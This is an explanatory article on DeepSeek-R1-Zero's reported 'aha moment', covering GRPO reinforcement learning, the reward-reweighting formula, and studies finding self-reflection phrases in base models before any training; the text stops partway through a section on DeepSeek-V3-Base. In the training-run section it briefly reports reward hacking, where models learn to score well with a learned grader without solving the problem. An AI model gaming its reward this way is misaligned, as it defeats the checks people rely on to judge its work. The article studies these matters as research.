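# The DeepSeek-R1-Zero "aha moment" and the self-reflection already present in base models

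## What DeepSeek reported about R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 alongside the better-known DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on mathematics, programming, science and logic problems by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and a computer program rewards the correct ones. The paper that accompanied the release, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reported that during this training the model began to stop partway through a solution, go back over its earlier steps and start again, although nobody had given it worked examples of this behaviour. The paper quotes one such passage, in which the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait.", and calls it an "aha moment".

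The phrase "aha moment" caught on, along with the idea that reinforcement learning had given a language model a new habit of self-criticism. Other researchers soon found similar passages in models that had gone through no reinforcement learning, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. They disagree about whether the training created the behaviour or made an existing behaviour more frequent. Much of that disagreement depends on how DeepSeek set up the run and what exactly the company claimed.

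### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by drawing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. The model learns the probabilities in pretraining, when the developer runs it over an enormous quantity of web pages, books and code and adjusts its parameters so that it predicts each next token better. The result is a base model, which does little more than continue text. Given a math question, the model may solve it, but it may also continue with a second question, as an exercise sheet would. It can also reproduce habits found in its training documents, including the way people sometimes stop and correct themselves when they work through a problem in writing.

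Most developers then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on questions paired with good answers written by people or other models. If many of those answers contain "let me check that", we would expect the model to write it too.

Reinforcement learning (RL) does not give the model example answers. The model samples its own answers, each answer receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. For some tasks, a fixed rule can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with a key or by running a program against tests. Rewards computed this way are called verifiable rewards. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to RL with verifiable rewards, a set-up now known as zero-RL. Because there was no SFT in between, any re-checking in the trained model must come from pretraining, RL,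 or both.

### The training run

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), an independent study of the R1 models, reports that this base model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

A base model does not reliably treat a question as something to answer, so DeepSeek placed each question in a fixed prompt template. The template introduces a conversation between a User and an Assistant, and says the Assistant first thinks through the reasoning "in the mind" and then gives the answer. It specifies one pair of tags, labelled "think", for the reasoning and another, labelled "answer", for the result. The question follows, and the model continues the text from there. The template does not tell the model to check its reasoning. DeepSeek wrote that it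 deliberately left out advice about method, such as a requirement to reflect, so that it could observe the model's "natural progression".

DeepSeek calculated the reward by adding the scores from two rules with equal weight. The accuracy rule gave 1 if the final answer, which the model had to present in a set form such as a box, matched the known answer, and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the code was run against a suite of tests. The format rule rewarded reasoning placed inside the proper tags. Neither rule depended on the length of an answer or on whether the model had rechecked its work. DeepSeek decided against learned reward models, which are neural networks trained to grade answers, because it had found that in long runs a model tends to find ways to score well with such a grader without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. It also excluded mathematical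 proofs because no simple rule can grade them.

To turn rewards into changes in the model, DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the model samples a group of answers, sixteen in this run. GRPO then gives each answer an advantage, which expresses how much better it did than the rest of its group: take the answer's reward, subtract the group's average reward, and divide by the group's standard deviation. For rewards r₁ to r₁₆ this is

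Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

Suppose that two of the sixteen answers are correct and that all sixteen follow the format, so the format reward is the same for each and cancels out. The average accuracy reward is then 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, which gives each correct answer an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. If eight of the sixteen were correct, the advantages would be +1 and −1. Correct answers are therefore reinforced more strongly when they are rare. If all sixteen answers fail, however, every reward equals the average, and the algorithm has no basis for preferring one answer to another.

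The algorithm raises or lowers the probability of each answer according to its advantage. To restrain these changes, it clips the change in an answer's probability that can count in a single update, and it applies a small penalty when the model drifts from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps. The advantage applies to the whole answer, so if a correct answer contains "wait, let me check", the update makes that phrase more probable along with the rest, whether or not it contributed to the success. Neither the template nor the reward contains any solution text, so the model itself sampled every sentence that the algorithm reinforced.

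DeepSeek also chose GRPO because of how it handles long answers. PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, needs a second network to predict the final reward from a partial answer, and DeepSeek argues that such predictions become less feasible once a model starts to revise what it wrote earlier. PPO also applies its penalty for drift to each token, which may discourage long answers, whereas GRPO left the model freer to write at length.

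DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. Each step sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers, for a total of about 5.3 million over the run. DeepSeek capped each answer at 32,768 tokens until around step 8,200 and at 65,536 tokens after that.

The main result is R1-Zero's improvement on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students whose numerical answers are easy to mark by rule. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2025) reports that the model answered 15.6 per cent of the problems correctly at the start of training and 77.9 per cent by the end. The January preprint gave the final score as 71.0 per cent. Both versions report 86.7 per cent when the model samples many answers to each problem and a majority vote picks one. During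 training, the average answer grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

With its score of 15.6 per cent, a base model that had only learned to predict text was already about as good at these problems as some of the best commercial assistants of the previous year. In DeepSeek's own tables, GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model of May 2024, scored 9.3 per cent on the same examination, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 16.0. Both had been through extensive training after pretraining. The ordinary chat version of DeepSeek-V3, which had no R1-style training, scored 39.2. The base model's score does not show that it approached the problems as R1-Zero later would, but RL started from a model that could already solve some of them.

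### The "aha" transcript

DeepSeek illustrates the new behaviour with a single answer, which it attributes to "an intermediate version" of R1-Zero without giving the training step. The problem is this: if a > 1, what is the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x? The model begins by squaring both sides, which gives a − √(a + x) = x². It announces that it will isolate the inner root, and writes

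(a − x²)² = a + x

It then expands the left-hand side and collects the terms:

x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0

After an ellipsis, DeepSeek's printed excerpt continues with the famous line: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The model proposes to re-evaluate the problem step by step. It copies out the original equation, squares both sides as before, and this time gets √(a + x) = a − x². It then writes that it could square both sides again, and the excerpt ends with another ellipsis.

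To judge what the interruption achieved, one needs the solution. The last equation is of the fourth degree in x, which is awkward, but it is only quadratic in a:

a² − (2x² + 1)a + (x⁴ − x) = 0

The discriminant of the quadratic in a is (2x² + 1)² − 4(x⁴ − x) = 4x² + 4x + 1 = (2x + 1)². Because this is a perfect square, the quadratic formula simplifies to a = x² + x + 1 or a = x² − x.

Squaring an equation can bring in false solutions, so each possibility has to pass a test against the original. In the original, x equals a square root and cannot be negative. The quantity a − x² also equals a square root, √(a + x), and cannot be negative either. If a = x² − x, then a − x² = −x, so x would have to be 0. But then a would be 0 as well, and the problem requires a > 1. That leaves x² + x + 1 = a, with the roots (−1 ± √(4a − 3))/2. Only the root with the plus sign is non-negative. The equation therefore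 has one real solution, and the sum asked for is

(√(4a − 3) − 1)/2

For a = 3 this gives x = 1, and indeed √(3 − √4) = 1.

Everything the model wrote before "Wait, wait" agrees with this. The squaring, the expansion and the fourth-degree equation are all correct. The only flaw is a skipped line, where the model writes that it will isolate the inner root and then gives the result of squaring it. On the second pass it includes the missing line, √(a + x) = a − x².

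That line might have been worth going back for. When a > 1, the fourth-degree equation has four real roots, which add up to 0 because it has no x³ term. A solver who forgot to test the roots would wrongly answer 0. The line the model had skipped contains the condition a − x² ≥ 0, which rules out two of the four. So the restart may have put the model on the way to a better answer. It may also have come after an error in the part that DeepSeek cut. We can't confirm either from the printed text, which stops before the model solves the equation, and DeepSeek does not say what answer the model finally gave.

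The word "wait" in the excerpt is a reflection marker, a phrase that signals reconsideration. The excerpt also shows self-reflection, which means going back over earlier steps within the same answer, because the model derives the equation again. It shows no visible self-correction, which would require the model to turn a wrong step or answer into a right one. Reflection markers are often taken as evidence of self-correction, but this excerpt, the most quoted example in the literature, does not support that inference.

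### What DeepSeek claimed, and how the wording changed

In the January preprint, DeepSeek writes that reflection and the exploration of alternative approaches "arise spontaneously" as answers grow longer, and that these behaviours are "not explicitly programmed" but emerge from the model's interaction with its training environment. It calls this development "self-evolution". It describes the "aha moment" as a phase in which the model learns to think longer about a problem by re-evaluating its first approach, and in the caption to the transcript it praises the "power and beauty of reinforcement learning".

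Much of DeepSeek's claim is about what the developers did, which was to train the model without instructions to reflect or examples of reflection, and the set-up supports this. The preprint does not test whether the base model would ever have reflected without the training, for example by sampling DeepSeek-V3-Base on the same problems and looking for "wait", as others later did. Early readers tended to repeat the claim in full. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025), in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, written at the Alan Turing Institute within weeks of the release, described self-reflection as an "emergent property", though they added that it needed further research "to unpick and evaluate". Marjanović and colleagues took R1-Zero to show that self-verification and apparent flashes of insight can come from reinforcement learning alone.

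The *Nature* version keeps the main idea but words parts of it more carefully. Its abstract still refers to the "emergent development" of self-reflection, and Guo and colleagues say they skipped SFT because they hypothesized that unrestricted RL would better encourage "new reasoning capabilities". But self-verification and reflection now "seemed to emerge organically", and R1-Zero "increasingly exhibits" reflective reasoning, which would also be true of a model that reflected occasionally from the start. The preprint described reinforcement learning as unlocking "new levels of intelligence", which the *Nature* version changes to "higher levels of capabilities". According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), the company reduced its anthropomorphic descriptions in response to the referees.

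The meaning of "aha moment" also changed between the preprint and the *Nature* paper. In the preprint, it refers to the model rethinking its approach within an answer. In *Nature*, DeepSeek identifies it by a sudden increase in the model's use of the word "wait" during reflections, documented with counts taken during training. An increase in the use of one word is much easier to measure than a change in how a model approaches a problem, but it is also a weaker finding.

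The *Nature* paper says, much as the preprint did, that the growth in thinking time was "driven only by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". But its methods section records that the team doubled the maximum length of an answer at about step 8,200, and that performance and answer length jumped as a result. This does not disprove the claim, since raising a limit does not teach a model to use the extra room. The change still matters when judging whether the model's behavior developed spontaneously, because DeepSeek's counts show "wait" climbing steeply from about step 8,000.

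DeepSeek makes two concessions that matter for the dispute. The first, in a revised and much longer edition of *DeepSeek-R1*, concerns R1, the model that most of the public encountered. To train R1, DeepSeek took correct, readable answers from R1-Zero and had human annotators rewrite some of them in a natural, conversational style. A language model used these as examples to rewrite many more, and people checked the output. DeepSeek then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on the result before any further RL. It did this largely for commercial reasons, since users find a first-person train of thought more engaging. R1 accordingly uses "I" often, whereas R1-Zero tends to use "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek warns that R1's vivid style may win unwarranted trust, and that the style primarily reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and is not a sign of human-like intelligence. R1's first-person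 reflections are therefore poor evidence of what RL does by itself. The warning does not cover the "aha" transcript, which comes from R1-Zero, although its phrase "I can flag here" is not quite typical of R1-Zero as DeepSeek describes it.

The other concession is in the conclusion of the *Nature* paper, where Guo and colleagues write that pretrained checkpoints, the saved models that come out of pretraining, "inherently have substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". They say that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power unlock this potential. A result in the preprint had pointed the same way. A similar RL run on a smaller base model, Qwen-32B, reached only 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024. Mercer and colleagues had also reported a remark among researchers that similar methods tried two years earlier had given much worse results, presumably because the base models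 were weaker.

DeepSeek's concession that the base model had the potential for re-checking does not show that the model already re-checked its answers. Any model that learns something in training had, in a weak sense, the potential to learn it. DeepSeek's sentence would be true of a base model that already writes "wait, let me check" once in a hundred answers and of one that never does.

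## What it means for reinforcement learning to create a behaviour

Reinforcement learning creates a behaviour when it trains a model to do something the base model never does. If the base model already writes "wait, let me check" once in a hundred answers, training that makes the phrase common has only amplified an existing behaviour. This distinction is hard to apply because a standard result in RL theory suggests that the method can only amplify, and because no amount of sampling can show that a language model never does something.

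### The reweighting formula

The reward and the drift penalty in GRPO combine into one objective, which many RL methods for language models share. For a given question, let π(y) be the probability that the model gives the answer y, π_ref(y) the probability that the reference model gives it, and R(y) the reward. The training looks for the π that maximises

E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward over the model's answers, and the second is the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the model's answers, so it is zero when the two models match and grows as they move apart. The coefficient β sets how strongly the model is penalised for moving away from the reference model.

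If π could be any distribution at all, the best choice would be

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where ∝ means that one divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a proof of a few lines. Take the derivative of the objective with respect to each π(y), add a constant λ to keep the total at 1, and set the result to zero:

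R(y) − β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for log π(y) gives log π_ref(y) + R(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer, and exponentiating gives the formula.

Each answer's new probability is therefore its old probability times a factor that depends only on its reward. An answer the reference model could not produce still has zero probability, however high its reward. Two answers with the same reward keep the same relative odds. If the model always gets a question wrong or always gets it right, the probabilities do not change, just as GRPO's advantages are zero in those cases. This is why *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favours training on questions of middling difficulty.

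Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out the case where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In his toy example, a question has five possible answers, to which the base model gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first three are correct. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimal probabilities approach 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0. The correct answers started with half the total probability, so their probabilities double as those of the wrong answers fall to zero. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model because it is the base model with its wrong answers removed.

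Filtering limits how much self-reflection can increase. On any one question, the filtered model re-checks its work exactly as often as the base model did in its correct answers. If the base model solved the question 40 per cent of the time, filtering can make any kind of answer at most 2.5 times as common.

The increase can still be dramatic when correct answers are rare. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, rewrite the formula to compare two answers, a and b:

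log(π*(a)/π*(b)) = log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) + (R(a) − R(b))/β

A rare answer overtakes a common one once its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds its initial disadvantage. Suppose the only correct answer starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000. At the optimum, its probability rises to about 1.5 per cent if β is 0.2 and about 69 per cent if β is 0.1. Li and Liu count such a jump as "elicitation", their word for amplification, if the base model could have produced the answer within a practical number of tries.

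### What a neural network does differently

The formula assumes that training can set the probability of each answer separately, as if the model were a table with a row for every possible text. In a neural network, all the probabilities come from the same parameters, so an update that makes "let me check" more likely in one algebra solution will probably make it more likely in other algebra solutions, and perhaps in geometry too, including in texts the model has never sampled.

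Generalisation of this kind may also combine skills that the model has only used separately. A base model might be able to write "wait", redo a multiplication and compare two results, yet almost never do all three in one solution. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, treats this as a separate case between amplifying a complete behaviour and teaching a missing skill. Experiments on synthetic tasks suggest that RL can sometimes teach such combinations. Qu therefore considers it ill-posed to ask whether RL creates capabilities without specifying what the base model can already do, including its component skills.

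DeepSeek's practice of replacing the reference model every 400 steps gives the training further room. Suppose that the model reached the optimum before each replacement. After n such stretches on the same questions, the formula becomes

πₙ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(nR(y)/β)

A single stretch with a penalty n times lighter would give the same result, so refreshing the reference does not by itself do more than reweight the starting model's outputs. With a real network, however, each new reference includes whatever the previous stretch generalised to, and the next stretch builds on that. R1-Zero's run had 26 stretches. If each had multiplied the odds of some habit by 1.5, the odds would have grown about 38,000-fold over the run.

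*DeepSeek-R1* gives the penalty coefficient β for R1-Zero as 0.001, which makes exp(1/β) a number with more than 400 digits. The formula describes the run only loosely, because GRPO uses advantages in place of raw rewards, but a penalty this small would have done little to stop the model from moving towards whatever scored well.

We also can't assume that the model would have ended up close to the filtered one. Dymetman argues that when a network cannot represent the filtered model exactly, which he considers usual, lowering β tends to push it towards a small number of correct answers. Without any penalty, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that keeps the base model's full variety. A habit of re-checking could spread to nearly every answer, or disappear, for reasons largely unrelated to how much it helps.

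Li and Liu accept that RL can help create capabilities, but they attribute this to what accompanies the reward, such as search, tools, feedback on intermediate steps or new information. R1-Zero's training had none of these, so on their account we should lean towards amplification. Their argument is strongest for updates that stay close to the base model, but by the later steps of R1-Zero's run, the model generating its training answers differed greatly from DeepSeek-V3-Base. The formula gives good reason to suspect amplification in such a run, but it does not prove it.

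### How a rare habit can rise suddenly

A simple model of selection shows why the sudden increase in R1-Zero's use of "wait" need not mean that a new behaviour appeared. It uses rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) describes as sampling answers from a language model, discarding those that a checker marks wrong, and training it on the rest.

Suppose a base model re-checks its work in 1 of 10,000 answers, and answers with a re-check are right 60 per cent of the time, the others 40 per cent. A checker keeps only the right answers. Out of a million answers, it keeps 60 of the 100 with a re-check and 399,960 of the 999,900 without one. The share of answers with a re-check rises from 0.01 to 0.015 per cent, and the odds of a re-check grow by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the model retrained on the kept answers reproduces the new share, and the two success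 rates stay the same, each further round multiplies the odds by 1.5 again.

| Rounds of selection | Answers that contain a re-check |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 6 | 0.11% |
| 12 | 1.3% |
| 18 | 13% |
| 23 | 53% |
| 30 | 95% |

A plot of this share would be almost flat for twelve rounds and then climb steeply, passing half of all answers in round 23. Nothing special happens when the climb begins, because the odds grow by the same factor in every round. The curve also reveals little about how common the habit was at the start. The share would have passed half in round 12 if the base model had re-checked in 1 of 100 answers, and in round 35 if it had re-checked in 1 in a million. A behaviour that really was new could follow the same curve once it had first appeared, so a sudden rise is not evidence against creation either.

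Re-checking does not have to make the answers right, because selection, like GRPO, reinforces everything in a correct answer. It only has to be correlated with correct answers, and the strength of that correlation mainly affects how fast the habit spreads. If answers with re-checking were right 55 per cent of the time and answers without it 45 per cent, the habit would take 46 rounds to appear in more than half of the answers.

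The example also relies on generalisation. A second round of selection on the same question would achieve nothing, because a model that had fully learned from the first would already give only correct answers, as in Dymetman's limit. The odds keep growing only if each round uses new questions and the habit carries over to them from earlier ones. So even a plain case of amplification goes beyond what the reweighting formula allows on a single question.

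### When a behaviour counts as absent

In the formula, an answer with a probability of zero can never appear, but language models do not assign probabilities of zero. A model computes a score for every token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Since e to any finite power is positive, every token has some chance of being chosen. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, point out that the same holds for every text of finite length, unless the sampling rules exclude it. If creating a behaviour means raising its probability from zero, every base model can already write "wait, let me check", and RL could never create any behaviour.

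A useful definition has to state how many answers were sampled from the base model. If a behaviour has probability s in each answer, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent answers is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. Suppose a researcher samples 500 answers from a base model and finds no re-checking. If the true rate were 0.6 per cent, this would happen about one time in twenty, so the researcher can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 0.6 per cent. With the same sample, the researcher would miss a behaviour that occurs in 1 of 10,000 answers 95 times out of 100.

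R1-Zero sampled 5.3 million answers during training. A behaviour that appeared in 1 of every 10,000 answers would have occurred roughly 530 times, even if training never made it more frequent, and about 20 times before DeepSeek first replaced the reference model. The algorithm could therefore reinforce behaviour far too rare for a researcher to notice in 500 samples. Qu reports a small example in which a version of Google's Gemma solved none of 150 test problems in 64 tries each but still improved under RL, apparently because it could occasionally solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems.

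RL amplifies a behaviour when it raises the frequency of something the base model already does at a measurable rate. It creates a behaviour when it produces one that the base model does not show at a stated sampling budget and under reasonable prompts. A finding of creation is always provisional because a larger sample may overturn it, whereas a few clear examples from the base model are enough to show that a behaviour was there before RL. Both definitions apply separately to the reflection marker, self-reflection and self-correction. For example, RL could amplify the use of the word "wait" while creating the ability to fix a mistake after writing it.

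Some cases will remain borderline. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) decided in advance to treat "wait" as absent from a model that writes it fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. One of their base models, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote the word once in 434,190 tokens. After RL, the model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, more than a hundred times as often. By their threshold, RL introduced the word, but one could also describe this as a very large amplification. The starting rate is uncertain because it rests on a single occurrence. Kou and colleagues suspect that "wait" was latent in the base model, because a late stage of its pretraining included more reasoning and synthetic data, though they could not establish whether this included reasoning traces.

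### Evidence that can separate the two

The most direct evidence is how often the base model shows the behaviour before any RL. If it re-checks its work in a measurable share of its answers, RL did not create re-checking. If none of the sampled answers contain re-checking, the base model may still do it at a rate too low to show up in a sample of that size.

Such counts depend on the prompt and on the sampling temperature, a number that divides the model's scores before the softmax. Lower temperatures favour tokens that are already likely. If a model choosing between two tokens gives "wait" a probability of 1 per cent at temperature 1, that probability drops to about 0.01 per cent at temperature 0.5. DeepSeek generated R1-Zero's training answers at temperature 1, so a search of the base model at a lower temperature could miss behaviour that was available during training. Researchers can vary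 the temperature and the prompt template to rule out one particular set-up as the cause of an apparent absence. Counts from trained models also vary between sampling runs. The Qwen3 model that Kou and colleagues tested after RL wrote "wait" 0.37 times per 1,000 tokens at temperature 0.6, but only 0.14 to 0.18 times in three other runs. Prompting a model to check its work is less useful, because it shows that the model can follow the instruction, not that it would re-check unprompted.

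Researchers can also look for the source of the behaviour in the training data. When a developer has released its data or intermediate models, they can search for reflective passages and find the stage at which the model starts to write them. If that stage precedes RL, RL is not the origin. Finding "wait" in a pretraining corpus is weaker evidence, because a model does not reproduce everything in its corpus at a noticeable rate.

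Experiments can also change the starting model or the reward. If the same RL procedure leads to reflection in one base model but not in another, RL with correctness rewards is not sufficient to produce it, and something in the starting model must matter. If "wait" becomes more common even when the reward is unrelated to correctness, the selection of correct answers cannot fully explain the increase.

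Researchers can also try to get the behaviour from the base model without any training, for instance by sampling it many more times or changing how it chooses tokens. A common measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, and base models often come close to RL-trained ones when k is large. If the behaviour appears this way, RL was not necessary for it, but if it doesn't, a larger budget or another method might still produce it. Pass@k results also need some checking by hand. Qu warns that with enough tries a model will hit the right answer by accident on tasks with few possible answers, and Wu and colleagues note that a checker that looks only at the final answer may pass faulty reasoning.

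A model may write "wait" more often without fixing more mistakes, and only a test of what happens after the word can rule that out. If answers containing "wait" are right no more often than comparable answers without it, selection for correctness cannot explain why the word spread, and there must be another cause, such as a general drift towards longer answers. The effect on correctness does not directly show whether the behaviour is new.

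## Self-reflection in models that have had no reinforcement learning

Within weeks of R1-Zero's release, several groups applied zero-RL to models of one to seven billion parameters and reported similar aha moments. *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study from Sea AI Lab in Singapore, sampled responses from a range of base models, including the ones most of these projects had started from. It found the same kind of self-reflective phrases before any RL training in every model family except Llama 3.

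### Markers in small base models

The pilot study covered Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math, DeepSeek-Math, Microsoft's Rho-Math and Meta's Llama 3. Liu and colleagues drew 500 problems from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, with an even spread across levels and subjects. Each model answered every problem eight times at each of ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, for a total of 40,000 answers per model.

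Liu and colleagues tried two prompt templates on each model and kept the one that made it follow instructions better. One was R1-Zero's. The other, from an open replication called SimpleRL-Zero, has instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. Human readers then checked which phrases in the answers signalled reflection. Liu and colleagues left out "wait" because a model can write it without reconsidering anything.

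| Base model | Template | Phrases found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math | SimpleRL-Zero | rethink, recheck, try again, let's correct it, verify the steps again |
| Rho-Math-7B | SimpleRL-Zero | recheck, re-evaluate, check again, try again |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | R1-Zero | let's try again, let's think again |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Zero | none |

The Qwen2.5 models produced the most reflection, and higher temperatures tended to bring out more of it.

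The pilot study's failure to find self-reflective phrases in Llama's answers does not show that the model never writes them. If the model had written none in 40,000 independent answers, its true rate would very probably be below 1 in 13,000. But the answers were not independent, since eight attempts at one problem at temperature 0.1 are nearly identical. Liu and colleagues also sampled with a top-p of 0.9, which removes a token from the draw whenever likelier tokens already account for 90 per cent of the probability. This can exclude a rare "let me recheck". Six weeks later, much the same team repeated the exercise. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama models frequently write "think again". A keyword match does not establish self-reflection, but the later result contradicts the pilot study's finding of none.

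Liu and colleagues also examined what the reflection in the pilot study accomplished. Without any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B corrected itself on the example question from SimpleRL-Zero's write-up. In other answers, it sometimes confirmed a correct result or replaced a wrong step with a right one. It also changed correct answers into wrong ones, in one case from x = 12 to x = 4, or kept reflecting without reaching a valid answer. Liu and colleagues call these last two patterns superficial self-reflection.

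To see how common this was, they counted reflection keywords in the answers of the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and found that most occurred in wrong answers. But in the group's later tests, the same model with a similar template solved only 33 per cent of MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems from the MATH collection. If about two thirds of its answers are wrong anyway, most keywords would fall in wrong answers even if they had no connection with correctness. An answer that repeats "let's recheck" twenty times also adds twenty to the total. The count shows that a keyword from this model is no sign of a correct answer, but it can't show whether reflecting made the answer better or worse.

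*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong et al., 2025) tested the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and counted five keywords in its answers: "wait", "recheck", "alternatively", "retry" and "however". The prompt contained no worked examples, to avoid influencing the form of the answers. The base model already wrote "recheck". This was not a result of random sampling, because the test was run at temperature 0, where a model always writes its most likely next token.

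A word that is missing from a model's answers at temperature 0 may still appear at temperature 1. If a model gives "wait" a 1 per cent chance at each of forty sentence breaks, about a third of its answers would contain the word at temperature 1, but none would at temperature 0.

Yeo and colleagues then trained the model by RL on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 52.0 to 77.4 per cent, but it used "recheck" no more often than before, and its use of the other reflection keywords did not noticeably increase. Yeo and colleagues suspect that the model, at seven billion parameters, was too small, or that it had seen too many short MATH-style solutions in pretraining. They could not test the first explanation on a 32-billion-parameter model because it needed too many processors.

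Yeo and colleagues also looked for text from which a base model could have learned to re-check its work. They had GPT-4o list typical re-checking phrases, such as "Wait, does that check out?", and searched for similar text in OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages that developers often use for pretraining. Many matches were forum threads in which several people propose approaches, notice errors and go back. Yeo and colleagues hypothesise that RL mainly teaches a model to recombine skills of this kind. They add that many forum matches are to be expected, because forums are a common source of OpenWebMath's pages. The people in these threads also correct one another, and a model would still have to turn that into correcting itself.

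### Drawing reflection out of a base model

In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH500 and found self-reflection in about 0.6 per cent of cases. If the model answered each problem once, 0.6 per cent is three answers, and the true rate could lie between roughly 0.1 and 1.7 per cent. The 17 keywords they used to detect self-reflection included "wait" and "try again", which Liu and colleagues had found to cause frequent false positives.

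In the example that Zhu and colleagues print, the model is given an increasing sequence of whole numbers in which overlapping groups of three terms are alternately geometric and arithmetic. The thirteenth term is 2016, and the model has to find the first. In the eighth step of a numbered list, it writes that it will reconsider the relationship between the two kinds of group, and at the end it answers 2. The correct answer is 504, which gives the sequence 504, 588, 686, 784 and so on up to 2016. The response contains a marker of self-reflection and apparently some re-examination, but no successful correction.

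Three answers are too few to study, so Zhu and colleagues devised a way to prompt more reflection. They took reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the same Qwen model after DeepSeek fine-tuned it on R1's answers, and cut each trace just before a reflection marker such as "wait". When the original base model continued the shortened traces, it reflected in 18.6 per cent of cases, whereas the fine-tuned model did so in nearly all.

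The base model can evidently tell, at least some of the time, where a "wait" would fit. But much of this result is due to the prompt, which contained a passage in the style of a reasoning model and stopped exactly where that model had paused to reconsider. A good predictor of text should give "wait" a higher probability there than elsewhere. The 18.6 per cent therefore measures how well the base model can continue someone else's reflection, and the 0.6 per cent remains the better estimate of what it does unprompted. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) uses "situational reflection" for a model that examines reasoning from another source and "self-reflection" for a model that examines its own. Even its test of self-reflection supplies a cue, by adding "Wait," after the model's wrong solution.

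At each layer, a language model represents every token by a list of numbers called a hidden state, and the last layer's hidden state determines the probabilities of the next token. Zhu and colleagues also compared the hidden states of tokens just before a reflection marker, often full stops, with those of the same tokens where no reflection followed within 100 tokens. In a two-dimensional plot, the two groups formed separate clusters in both the base model and the fine-tuned one. The groups overlapped in the early layers and separated more clearly in the later ones.

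Some separation between hidden states is unavoidable. If a model is about to write "wait" after one full stop and "Therefore" after another, its final hidden states have to differ, because identical states would give each word the same probability in both places. The separation in the middle layers is more interesting, but it might reflect a difference in the surrounding text, such as an unexpected result in the calculation.

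An intervention gives stronger evidence. Zhu and colleagues subtracted the average non-reflective state from the average reflective one to get a direction v, and changed the model's hidden states h while it was writing:

h′ = h + α⟨h, v⟩v

The term ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the state already points along v, and α sets the strength of the push. The model's parameters do not change. With a suitable positive α, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on MATH500 rose from 27.5 to 36.9 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B's from 44.8 to 56.8, while the 7B model's answers roughly doubled in length. Making the 7B model continue by adding "wait" to the end of short answers raised its score only to 46.0 per cent, although the answers became longer still. So v captures something useful that the word alone does not. It may be a disposition to re-check or a more general tendency to work in smaller steps, since higher accuracy and longer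 answers are compatible with both. Either way, the base model already had the means to solve these extra problems, although Zhu and colleagues needed traces from a trained model to find the direction.

### DeepSeek-V3-Base

Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models, which are not typical base models. In their March paper, Liu and colleagues gave six base models questions without any template and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judge whether each output was an attempt to answer. The Qwen2.5 models did so every time, as a chat model would.

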